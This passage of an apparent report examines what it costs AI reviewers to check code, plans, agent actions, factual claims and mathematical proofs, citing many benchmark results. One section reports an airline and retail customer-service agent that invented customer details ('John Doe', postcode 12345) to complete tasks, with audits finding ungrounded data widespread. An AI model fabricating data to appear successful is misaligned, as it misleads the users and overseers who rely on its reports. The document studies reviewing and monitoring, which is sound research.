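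More compute may not make up for a reviewer's poor training, even on short programs. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to pick the correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. The programs averaged about 200 to 300 tokens. Combining several answers from the same model brought only modest gains, too small to make up for leaving out any of the three main parts of the training.

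### How length affects what a reviewer catches

TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content* reports early data from Anthropic, whose reviewer found problems in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. By these figures, however, it found fewer problems per line in the long changes, at most 7.5 per 1,000 lines compared with at least 10 in the short ones.

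These are counts of findings, so they don't measure how many problems the reviewer missed. Long changes may contain more routine code with fewer faults per line, or the reviewer may examine them less closely. The token counts fit the second explanation, because in Gullstrand Heander and colleagues' data a change ten times as long received only two to four times as many tokens, or 20% to 40% as many per line.

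Even a reviewer that examines every line equally well needs more rounds to clear a long change than a short one. Suppose it has a 60% chance of finding each fault in each round, independently, and the proposer fixes whatever it finds without adding new faults. Three rounds then give a better than 90% chance of removing a single fault. With ten faults, the reviewer will almost certainly find at least one in the first round, but it needs five rounds for a 90% chance of removing them all. If the reviewer is unable to detect one of the ten, more rounds won't remove it.

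Reviewers spend more tokens per line on short changes, so splitting a long change into smaller ones would probably increase the tokens spent on each line. But the reviewer would then have to search the codebase separately for each part, and faults can arise from how the parts interact. If the edit to the search function and a new caller are in separate changes, a reviewer that reads only the changed lines could reasonably accept both, and the program would still crash.

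## Reviewing plans and factual claims

A reviewer can test a program by running it, but checking a plan to open a second shop, or a report's claim that a town's population fell by 8%, requires facts outside the text. The reviewer has to know those facts, look them up or predict them.

### Plans with every rule written down

Some plans come with all the information a reviewer needs to check them. The standard input language for automated planning programs is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description gives the starting situation, the goal, and each possible action's effects and preconditions, which must be true before the action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) defines a valid plan as a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal. The program VAL, which *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) traces to 2004, can check whether a plan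 is valid without using a language model.

Suppose a van is at a depot and a box of vaccine is at a warehouse. The goal is to have the box at a clinic and the van back at the depot.

| Step | What must be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive to the warehouse | Van at depot | Van at warehouse |
| 2. Load the box | Van at warehouse, box at warehouse | Box in van |
| 3. Drive to the clinic | Van at warehouse | Van at clinic |
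| 4. Unload the box | Van at clinic, box in van | Box at clinic |
| 5. Drive to the depot | Van at clinic | Van at depot |

The validator in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) checks that it can read each action, that the action's preconditions hold at that point, and that the goal holds at the end. In this example, that means looking up seven preconditions and two goal facts. If the proposer swaps the first two steps, the plan fails immediately because the van isn't at the warehouse. If it leaves out the unloading step, the van can still make every journey, but the plan fails the final check because the box is still in the van.

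Finding a plan can take much more work than checking one. With four possible actions at each step, there are 1,024 five-step sequences and about a million ten-step sequences, but checking ten steps takes only about twice as many lookups as checking five. As with the exam timetables, a claim that no plan exists is harder to check, though *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that planning programs can prove and certify such claims.

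The validator's verdict is reliable only if the description it works from is correct. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark on which language models nearly always wrote descriptions with valid syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of the descriptions correctly captured the task. Given a wrong description, VAL would approve plans that solve the wrong problem.

### Language models as plan validators

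When the rules are in ordinary language, a team can have a language model check the plan instead. This worked poorly in early studies. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues found that a model judging its own plans accepted many wrong ones. In 2024, Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld puzzles, where blocks must be moved into a given arrangement. It solved 40% of the puzzles, 55% when it could criticise and revise its own plans, and 87% when a perfect validator told it which plans were wrong.

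In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) closed most of that gap with better instructions. They told Gemini 1.5 Pro to look up each action's preconditions, decide whether they held, and write down the new situation, which is VAL's procedure carried out in words. The model's success rate on similar puzzles rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% with a majority vote over five critiques. A perfect validator would have raised it to 91.5%.

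The table gives results from a test of which instructions mattered, run on 1,000 larger puzzles. Each row adds one instruction to those in the row above. The calls include both writing and criticising plans, and each puzzle allowed up to ten revisions.

| Instructions for the critique | Puzzles solved | Model calls per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Reason through the plan | 57.5% | 3.4 |
| Check each action | 64.0% | 4.1 |
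| Follow the three-step procedure | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Use the formal rules of the puzzle | 79.5% | 6.1 |

Without any critique the model solved about 56%, so a general request to think about the plan barely helped. The better instructions led to more calls because the model rejected more of its plans. Using two critiques instead of one raised the success rate to about 84.5% and the number of calls to 12.2. A tie counted as a rejection, so both critiques had to accept. Five critiques did no better than two. Most of the remaining mistakes were wrong plans that the model accepted.

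Bohnet and colleagues had each model review itself, so they didn't test a weaker reviewer. Gemma 2, an open model with 27 billion parameters, didn't improve at all on Blocksworld by reviewing its own plans. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) compared two reviewers on the same plans. GPT-5 judged 99.6% of them correctly, even at low reasoning effort, while the older GPT-4o judged 80.4% correctly. GPT-4o's precision and recall imply that it accepted only about 3% of the invalid plans but rejected 32% of the valid ones. Valmeekam and colleagues reported the opposite error.

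Ramani and colleagues also had the models translate each plan into a formal description for a checking program. With GPT-5, this took three times as long as judging the plan directly. About 7% of the translations led to no verdict, and 95.9% of the verdicts from the rest were right. Some translations passed the check even though they didn't fully reflect the original plan. A formal check is therefore worth adding only if the translation is more reliable than the reviewer's own reading.

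In both experiments, the models received all the rules of the task, and VAL could have settled every case without using any tokens. Neither experiment tested whether a model would notice a missing rule.

### Plans that depend on the world

The vaccine plan passes every formal check, but it would fail if the road were closed or the clinic's fridge were full. The description assumes that driving to the clinic gets the van there. To judge whether the vaccine will arrive in usable condition, a reviewer needs facts that neither the plan nor its rules contain, and it has to think to ask for them.

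In *VerifyLLM* (2025), five language models with at most 3 billion parameters each wrote task plans for robots and omitted an average of 10 to 11 necessary actions per plan, including safety checks and preparatory steps. Stronger models would probably omit fewer. But to find omissions in any proposer's plan, the reviewer has to know what a complete plan would contain, and judges are already poor at noticing missing steps in worked solutions.

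Other people's reactions are even harder to check. Suppose a shop buys lamps for $7 each and sells 1,000 a month at $10, making a profit of $3,000. A proposer recommends cutting the price to $9. If the shop's rival does nothing, sales rise to 1,800 and profit to $3,600. If the rival also cuts its price, sales reach only 1,100 and profit falls to $2,200. The price cut pays off on average only if the chance of the rival matching it is below about 43%. A reviewer can confirm this arithmetic in a few hundred tokens, but it still won't know how likely the rival is to match the cut. A month's trial in one branch might provide some evidence.

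AI research agents regularly face this problem with their own plans. They can propose a change to a machine-learning system in a few lines, but many changes don't help, and much of the agents' time and compute goes to experiments they later discard, according to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026). It cites earlier work in which models picked the better of two ideas more often than chance. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a specially trained system outperformed human experts at predicting which ideas would work, although the researchers couldn't rule out that it relied on irrelevant features of the text.

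Predictions like these can help a team decide what to try first, but accepting a plan without a trial requires much greater accuracy. *SciPredict* (2026) found large gaps in accuracy and calibration (how well confidence matches actual success) when leading models predicted the results of natural science experiments. Models in the benchmark also judge whether an outcome can be predicted without running the experiment. A reviewer that could judge this reliably could stop using tokens and request a trial when the outcome wasn't predictable.

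### Checking an agent as it acts

A reviewer doesn't have to predict everything in advance if it can check each action just before the agent takes it. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the downsides of such checks on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a retailer. In the baseline, a single model chose each action and the system carried it out immediately. In the reviewed versions, the same model also acted as a planner, which chose the next move, and as a reviewer, which could reject an action. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the last proposal anyway. The researchers tried one reviewer with general instructions and another with the company's rules.

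The reviewed versions used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the baseline. Planning, reviewing and retrying together therefore took 1.0 to 1.8 times as many tokens as the original agent. The study doesn't separate the three, so reviewing alone took at most that many. With GLM-4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, the average airline conversation rose from 58,000 tokens to 130,000, but one in 20 used more than 355,000.

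Task success hardly changed. With GPT-OSS-20B, the larger of the two models, it rose from 22.7% to between 23.3% and 25.3% for the airline and stayed between 20.0% and 21.5% for the retailer. With GLM-4-9B, it fell from 28.7% to about 26% for the airline and rose from 4.9% to 5.5% for the retailer. Each airline figure comes from 150 conversations, so the differences could be due to chance.

Besides raising task success, another reason to review an agent is to keep it from breaking rules. Sah and colleagues also counted safe successes, in which the agent completed the task without breaking a rule, and found that they stayed below about 5% in every version. In one baseline conversation, a customer was reluctant to share identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the task counted as a success. The researchers report that the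 reviewer stopped 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden actions in the retail conversations. That is hard to reconcile with their own audit, which found invented or ungrounded data in 93.7% of that model's retail conversations across the three versions.

When the reviewer did reject an action, the agent usually failed to find an acceptable alternative. In one case, though, adding a reviewer with general instructions raised GLM-4-9B's safe successes for the airline from 1 to 8 in 150 conversations, so the tokens used per safe success fell from about 8.7 million to 2.4 million. Larger models might recover from rejections more often. Sah and colleagues also suggest using a short program to confirm that every identifier the agent uses came from an earlier step in the conversation, which would catch the most common violation without a language model.

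### Checking facts from memory

The cheapest way to check a factual claim is to ask a model whether it is true, without a web search. This can work even when the model couldn't have produced the fact itself. The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model can produce correct answers and how well it can recognise them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes the gap for facts, which depends on memory, from the gaps for computational problems, such as timetables, and for matters of taste.

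When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When it was given scores to judge, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If two people each propose a score and only one is right, the model will therefore accept only the right score about 70% of the time, only the wrong score about 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

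To find out where the gap comes from, Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise each fact before they could produce it, and kept that ability longer when later trained on other material. But when the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer and still accepted the old one as correct. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed traces of the same problem with weekly music charts. Compared with other songs from the top ten, they were more likely to accept one that had held the same position a week earlier or later. A reviewer working from memory may therefore approve a claim that used to be true.

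Smaller models were much worse at rejecting false statements. The table averages results for stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The false statements were close to the truth, such as a closing price off by up to 2%.

| Model | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | False statements accepted with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 82% | 36% | 39% |
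| GPT 5.4 mini | 71% | 46% | 57% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 49% | 71% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 17% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 25% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 78% | 44% | 37% |

Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium made all three GPT models accept more false statements. Flash Lite accepted fewer, but its acceptance rate for true statements also fell, from 78% to 63%. Reasoning can't recover a basketball score that the model never learned, so a larger token budget does little to help a reviewer that has only its memory.

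GPT 5.4 nano often declined to answer when asked for an obscure fact, but no model declined to judge a claim about one, though the judging instructions asked only for "true" or "false". A second model's review also helps less than it might, because both models can accept the same false claim. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted the same false stock prices 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

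### The cost of looking facts up

A reviewer that can't rely on its memory has to search, which can easily make checking cost more than writing. *VEX-Bench* found that the average article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to fact-check, an R of 12.4. Web searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost, but the checker's tokens alone cost more than four times as much as the article.

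| Article written by | Writing (cents) | Checking: tokens (cents) | Checking: searches (cents) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 6.03 | 9.44 | 3.6 |
| Average of all articles | 1.45 | 6.40 | 11.46 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 6.87 | 13.79 | 147 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 7.24 | 14.36 | 169 |

R varies widely mainly because some of the proposers were very cheap. Writing costs differ by a factor of 33 between Gemini and Grok, but checking costs differ by a factor of only 1.4. The checker was always Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs far more per token than the cheapest proposers, so the ratio of 169 has little bearing on a weak reviewer checking a strong model.

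Switching to a cheaper reviewer would reduce R by a smaller proportion than the token price. Claude Haiku 4.5 costs a third as much per token as Sonnet, but if it used the same number of tokens, the average R would fall only from 12.4 to 9.4, because the searches would cost the same. If searches were also cheaper, at 1 cent each, it would fall to about 4.6. But Haiku might need more searches or tokens, and the cost figures don't include error rates.

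The articles were also deliberately false or misleading. One serious falsehood is enough to reject an article, so a check can end early, but a false claim can also take many searches because no page confirms it or addresses it directly. The ratio for an honest report with an occasional mistake could therefore be higher or lower.

### Reports with hundreds of claims

AI research agents now write long reports that combine many sources and can contain hundreds of claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested AI checkers on individual sentences from such reports. The paper's own checker reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, asks detailed questions about each one, and repeats this if the evidence is insufficient. The paper also tested checking related claims in groups and using GPT-Researcher, an existing research agent. All the checkers in the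 table ran on GPT-4.1. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Checker | Cost per claim | Accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | $0.18 | 69.1% | about 78% |
| GPT-Researcher with deeper search | $0.28 | 68.3% | about 81% |
| *DeepFact* checker, groups of ten | $0.21 | 76.3% | about 44% |
| *DeepFact* checker, groups of five | $0.30 | 77.9% | about 39% |
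| *DeepFact* checker, one claim at a time | $1.16 | 83.4% | about 25% |

GPT-Researcher accepted nearly every supported claim, but it also accepted most unsupported ones because it treated a source on the same topic as sufficient evidence. Deeper searches only gave it more such sources. Checking claims in groups cuts the cost by more than 80%, but checking ten at a time lets through almost twice as many unsupported ones. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from grouping as minor, but the increase in unsupported claims matters more to a team that wants to keep false claims out of accepted reports.

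At $1.16 per claim, checking a report with 100 claims costs $116, so R is above 1 unless the report cost more than that to write. Checking the claims in groups of ten costs $21. The full checker also rejected about 12% of supported claims, so a 100-claim report with no errors would still get about 12 objections. Turning down every report with an objection would leave almost none accepted, so a team has to budget for rechecking rejected claims.

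The error rates are uncertain. Working alone, specialists with PhD-level training correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. Huang and colleagues then showed them AI checkers' verdicts and evidence over three rounds, and the accuracy of the labels rose to 90.9%. Two of those rounds used the *DeepFact* checker, so the final labels may favour it.

Some methods cost far less, but the low price sometimes comes with poor accuracy. *ClaimCheck* (2025), which uses small models, costs about 1 cent per claim, compared with 3 cents for GPT-4o with web search. *DEER* (2025) checks 1,000 claims for $0.95, less than a thousandth of the price of the full *DeepFact* checker. It reports 77.0% accuracy on 100 claims labelled by people, but 82 of those claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have scored 82%. It scored 88.5% on a set that included claims the researchers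 had made false by reversing their meaning or changing a number, but a research agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot. Four older checkers, which compare each claim with short excerpts from search results, cost almost nothing to run, but none exceeded 58.5% accuracy on the *DeepFact* claims.

Checking every claim in a report doesn't reveal what the report left out. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tests for omissions by checking each report against a list of points from Wikipedia that it should cover. Assessing 12 reports this way took 3,695 judgments, or about 300 per report. A reviewer can make each judgment just by reading the report, but someone has to know which points belong on the list.

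## Reviewing informal mathematical proofs

In principle, a reviewer can check a mathematical proof using only its text and theorems that mathematicians have already proved, without any facts about the world. But informal proofs, the kind people write for each other, leave out whatever the writer expects the reader to fill in. A proof that a computer can check has no such gaps, but few proofs are written in that form. With an informal proof, the reviewer has to work out each missing step itself to find out whether the gap can be filled.

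### What a skipped step costs

Suppose a proposer claims that n⁵ − n is a multiple of 30 for every whole number n. Its proof is that the expression equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1) × (n² + 1), and it follows that 30 divides it. A reviewer can confirm the first part by multiplying out the brackets. For the second part, it has to work out why 2, 3 and 5 all divide the product:

- The first three factors are consecutive numbers, so at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3.
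- If n leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 5, one of those same three factors is a multiple of 5.
- If the remainder is 2 or 3, none of them is, but n² + 1 is, because 2² + 1 = 5 and 3² + 1 = 10.

The words "it follows that" replace this whole argument, which is several times as long as the proof. If the proposer had claimed 60 instead of 30, the proof would have looked just as convincing, but the claim would have been false, because n = 2 gives 30, which isn't a multiple of 60.

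The effect of a gap like this on the cost ratio R depends on how the gap arose. If the proposer worked through the remainders in its hidden reasoning but left them out of the write-up, its cost already includes that work, and a cheaper reviewer repeats it at a lower price per token. If the proposer never did the work, only the reviewer's cost includes it, and R can easily rise above 1.

AI-written proofs tend to have gaps where filling them takes the most work. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems with unpublished solutions, with about 30 mathematicians as referees. The referees repeatedly found proofs that worked out routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps. Some proofs appealed to "standard arguments", and others cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. A reviewer checking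 such a citation has to find and read the paper, then either prove the missing result itself or reject the proof.

Weak reviewers often avoid the work of checking a gap in a proof because they overlook it. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, had six models judge competition proofs that people had graded. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B made up a missing justification and then accepted the proof. The four smaller models' false acceptance rates averaged 13.3 percentage points higher than those of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points.

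A reviewer that can't solve a problem may find the gap in a proof and still accept the proof, because it underestimates how much work is needed to fill the gap. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of GPT-5.5-Pro writes proofs and another criticises them. On one First Proof problem, the critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected for relying on an unsupported technical claim. When the researchers showed the model the proof again, it partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. It recognised how much was missing only after it had read the human solution.

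### Checking every step

Checking each step separately should make gaps harder to overlook. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI reviewers do this, using 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent competition problems. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees, spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it was false, built on an earlier mistake or lacked enough support. Most of the problems were open-ended, so a reviewer couldn't just compare final answers.

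The weakest reviewers accepted almost everything. Judging by the published scores, Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones, while the much better gpt-oss-20B accepted about 93% and 43%. Another open model accepted a general claim even though the solution had shown it for only one value.

Longer reasoning improved scores. On a 100-point scale where accepting every step scores zero, gpt-oss-20B rose from 60 at low effort to 71 at high effort, and gpt-oss-120B rose from 61 to 75. A majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort checks barely improved gpt-oss-20B's score. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a reviewer has to work through the steps in order, so longer reasoning helps more than several rushed judgments. The voting rule may also explain the small gain, since Huang and colleagues found that extra checks helped more when a single objection was enough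 to reject a proof.

The study also found that models were more accurate at judging the steps of their own solutions than at writing them, which the researchers take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. That is a low bar, because a reviewer that accepts every step is right exactly as often as the steps are correct, so it would tie on this comparison without catching any errors.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* re-examined the 42 solutions that experts had labelled fully correct and found that five were wrong. One of the five was about a large rectangle cut into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. The solution claimed that every cut must run all the way across, because three rectangles would meet at the end of a shorter cut. One wide rectangle on top of two narrow ones is a counterexample. The cut between the narrow rectangles stops at the middle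 of the wide rectangle's bottom edge, where only two rectangles have a corner. A reviewer can check this counterexample in seconds, but it has to doubt the claim before it will look for one.

### Rewriting a proof before checking it

Informal proofs usually leave out what each step depends on, so some systems rewrite them first. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* evaluates a system in which one model rewrites a solver's answer as a chain of small steps. Each step must rest on a citation, a computation or something given in the problem, and a judge for that type of step checks it. Another model filters out petty objections, and the system attempts repairs before certifying the answer or declining to. The system can also add an unstated premise if it classifies the premise as a standard convention.

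Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes usually takes a few sentences, but in an example trace the system expanded it to 16 steps. A judge rejected the second step because the rewrite had shortened a label, and the filter for petty objections overruled the judge.

This is the system whose λ was about 8.5 in output tokens, or 19.15 if input tokens count equally. With small open models on GPQA's science questions, it certified 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of the certified answers were right, compared with 56.3% of first attempts. About the same number of output tokens would produce eight attempts. Accepting an answer only when all eight agreed also covered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of those answers were right. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 8.2 points in favour of voting to 18.5 in favour of certification, so it is unclear which is better. Voting over 30 attempts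 used 57% more total tokens than certification and covered 41% of the questions, and 92.7% of those answers were right.

Many of the refusals came from failed rewrites rather than from the mathematics. In a diagnostic run, 88 of 100 problems ran to completion, and 52 of those ended with an invalid rewrite that no judge saw. The rewriting model often put the label of a fact where the answer belonged. In a separate comparison, replacing only that model raised the share of certified attempts from 14.5% to 30%. A team that logs every refusal as a detected error would overestimate such a reviewer, so it needs to count failed rewrites separately.

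A right answer can also come with a bad argument. The researchers gave the 105 certified chains to stronger models from outside the system, without showing them the correct answers. These auditors accepted only 61% to 68% of the chains, depending on how the researchers combined their verdicts. Some rejections may be mistaken, because the auditors saw shortened versions and no person checked their verdicts. The added premises look like one weakness, since the answer was right for 52 of the 54 chains without an added premise but only 40 of the 51 with one.

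Rewriting has worked better in tests on actual proofs with stronger models. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model divide a proof into modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and check each one. They tested this on 16 First Proof solutions in which the referees had described 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with the modules and 54% with the original text, and about three quarters of its objections were correct either way. Repeating the check raised the share found with the modules to 71% but hardly changed the share found with the original text. On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5.4 mini did worse checking the original steps one at a time than checking modules, whether or not it could see the rest of the proof.

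Modules also reduce the amount of reading. Suppose a proof has 40 steps of 100 tokens each. A reviewer that rereads the whole proof for each step reads 160,000 tokens, while one that reads 40 modules of 400 tokens each, including their premises, reads 16,000. Rewriting the proof into modules takes tokens too, but Barkallah and colleagues found that the modules didn't get longer as the proofs did, so the reduction grows with the length of the proof.

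Stricter checking usually rejects more correct proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) compared four review methods on 21 research-level proofs, using versions of GPT-5.4. The strictest required the reviewer to write out the full argument for every step and support every outside theorem with a proof or a precise source. The table gives averages over three runs.

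| Method | Wrong proofs accepted (of 10) | Correct proofs rejected (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole proof | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Read the whole proof strictly, sentence by sentence | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Check each sentence in a separate step | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Write out every step in full | 0 | 3.0 |

Accepting none of only ten wrong proofs is still compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to about 30%. The three correct proofs that the strictest method rejected relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. In two of them, the reviewer objected to dividing by numbers that the stated definition allows to be zero, though specialists assume they are positive. A reviewer that doesn't know a convention won't necessarily discover it by reasoning more.

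Strict instructions can do much more harm than this. When Naik and colleagues used a prompt that required step-by-step grading, models rejected many more correct proofs. GPT-5.2's accuracy, averaged over correct and wrong proofs, fell by 27.3 points. The researchers suspect that the models missed how later parts of a proof resolve apparent problems in earlier ones.

### Finding errors and judging them separately

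A reviewer can search aggressively for errors without rejecting every proof if a separate check decides which objections matter. OSVerify, the system in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, does this. It splits a proof into two parts, splits each part again, and looks for errors in the whole proof and in every part, always with the full text available. It then repeatedly classifies each reported error as substantial, minor or unreal, and rejects the proof if any one error is classified as substantial often enough.

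Judging a specific objection is easier than judging a whole proof. On research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b gave a random wrong proof a worse score than a random correct one 68% of the time. When it scored suspected errors, it ranked a substantial error above a minor or nonexistent one 90% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's verdicts on the suspected errors were treated as correct.

The table shows where OSVerify's estimated 187,000 tokens per *Hard2Verify* solution went, counting input and output equally.

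| Stage | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|
| Splitting the proof | 51,700 |
| Looking for errors | 43,700 |
| Judging each suspected error 16 times | 91,600 |

Each solution had about 3.4 suspected errors, which works out to about 27,000 tokens to judge each one. The number of tokens a review takes therefore depends on the number of suspected errors as well as the proof's length, so a correct proof in an unusual style could take many tokens to accept.

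The number of judgments needed per error depends on how many correct proofs a team is willing to reject. When OSVerify could reject 10% of correct proofs, a few judgments per error did nearly as well as many. When it had to accept every correct proof, going from 10 judgments to 30 raised the share of wrong research proofs it caught from 39% to 57%. Training the model that judges errors saved far more tokens. The trained version caught 58% of the wrong research proofs with little more than a quarter of the tokens.

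The false acceptance rate also determines how much work reaches the next reviewer. Suppose only 5% of the proofs are correct, as might happen with very hard problems, and the first reviewer is allowed to reject 5% of the correct ones. At the false acceptance rates measured on research-level proofs, the next reviewer would read about 14 proofs for each correct one if the first reviewer gave 16 verdicts on each whole proof, and about nine if it used OSVerify. Both figures are probably too low because they are based on optimistic error rates.

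### Stronger reviewers

Many of the reviewers in these experiments are far behind the best models of late 2026, but even the best models miss errors. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, tested 11 models on 200 mathematics papers with 717 known issues. GPT-6 Astra found 77% of the issues, but it found every known issue in only 92 of the papers, and no other model did so in more than 49.

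All 11 models missed the same 72 issues. The average model found 50% of the issues in formal results and 35% of the places where the text claims more than the mathematics supports. Even if each model had found only 35% of all the issues, they would all have missed only about six if their misses had been independent. Strong models evidently tend to miss the same issues too, so a panel of them can't guarantee a complete review.

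How a strong model reviews a proof still matters. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error, but OSVerify then found one. Running on frontier models, OSVerify also found a mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints that the company's own review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held. Successes like these are not enough to estimate an error rate.

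A reviewer's memory of earlier drafts can make it too lenient. In Schmitt and colleagues' system, the critic normally keeps its conversation history while the author revises the proof. On one problem, it accepted an incomplete proof in seven different rounds, and a fresh critic without that history rejected it every time. A fresh critic also doesn't have to reprocess the old drafts. The whole system cost about $350 per problem and solved six of nine problems, compared with $12 and four solved for a single query to the same model. The $350 includes revising proofs, consulting other models and running calculations, as well as review.

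### Choosing how to check a proof

**Checking the whole proof** makes sense as a first pass, and it may be enough if the proof is short and the proposer is usually right. Some faults, such as a missing case or a proof of the wrong statement, are visible only when the proof is read as a whole. Two of the solutions that Schmitt and colleagues sent to mathematicians correctly solved an easier problem than the one posed. A reviewer that misreads the problem in the same way as the proposer is unlikely to notice this, so it should compare the statement being proved with the original question before looking at any steps.

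Checking step by step is worth its cost when the proof is long and accepting a wrong one would do real harm. The best results came from systems that listed the premises for each step or judged each objection separately. Only telling the model to be strict did badly. A very weak reviewer may be unable to rewrite the proof with premises listed for each step, so a stronger model should do that, at a higher price per token. If only the final answer matters and it is short enough to compare, the team should try voting first.

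Asking the proposer for a fuller proof is the better choice when the reviewer can't fill a gap, or when several checks would each have to fill the same one. Suppose the proposer needs w tokens to write out the missing step, which saves the reviewer g tokens in each of k checks, and a proposer token costs d times as much as a reviewer token. The request then lowers the total cost if kg > dw. For example, if d = 10 and w = 500, writing out the step costs as much as 5,000 reviewer tokens. If g = 2,000, the request lowers the total cost only if there are at least three checks, which together save 6,000 reviewer tokens.

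The reviewer's request should identify the specific gap in the proof. AI systems already tend to write out the routine parts in detail, so asking for "more detail" may only make those parts longer. For the proof about n⁵ − n, the reviewer could ask why 5 divides the product when n leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 5. The proposer can answer in one line, which the reviewer can check almost immediately.

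## Making the proposer supply evidence that is cheap to check

A proposer that explains why 5 divides n⁵ − n does a small part of the reviewer's work. A certificate, such as a working timetable for the claim that the exams fit into ten slots, does more of that work, but producing it still takes effort.

Suppose an output costs $10 to produce and $20 to check, so R is 2. A certificate costs the proposer another $30 and cuts the cost of the check to $1. The certificate counts as production, so R falls to 1/40, or 0.025, but the total rises from $30 to $41. A fall in R can therefore hide a rise in spending. The total falls only if

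**cost of the certificate + cost of the remaining check < cost of checking without it**

A certificate that fails this test can still be worth having. If two customers each check the output, the total cost is $50 without the certificate and $42 with it. A weak reviewer may also be unable to reach the required error rate without a certificate, however much it spends.

### Formal proofs

The strictest certificate is a formal proof, which spells out every step in a language such as Lean so that a program can check it. The check uses no language model, so it works equally well for a weak reviewer and a strong one. Most of the work is in writing the proof. Quinn Dougherty defines the verification burden as the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it and giving it basic tests. If an AI agent uses 100 tokens to write a program and 1,000 to prove it correct, the burden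 is 10.

Dougherty puts the burden at 5 for seL4, the kernel (core) of an operating system, whose developers proved that its 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification says. The proof took about 20 person-years. Dividing that by 4 person-years for the code gives 5, but the 4 is a software tool's estimate for code of that size. The developers spent 2.2 person-years on design and code, which makes the burden about 9. However, only 11 of the 20 person-years went into the proof of seL4 itself, and most of the rest went into general tools. Counting just those 11 gives a burden of 5 again. The developers expected a similar project to need 6 person-years for the proof and 2 for the kernel, a burden of 3.

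Ordinary use of the kernel, in student projects and work on a second version, had turned up 16 defects in the code, and the last stage of the proof turned up another 144. But a proof has to be updated whenever the code changes. The developers added one small feature in a day and updated the proof in less than a week. Another change, to under 5% of the code, took about a person-year of new proof work.

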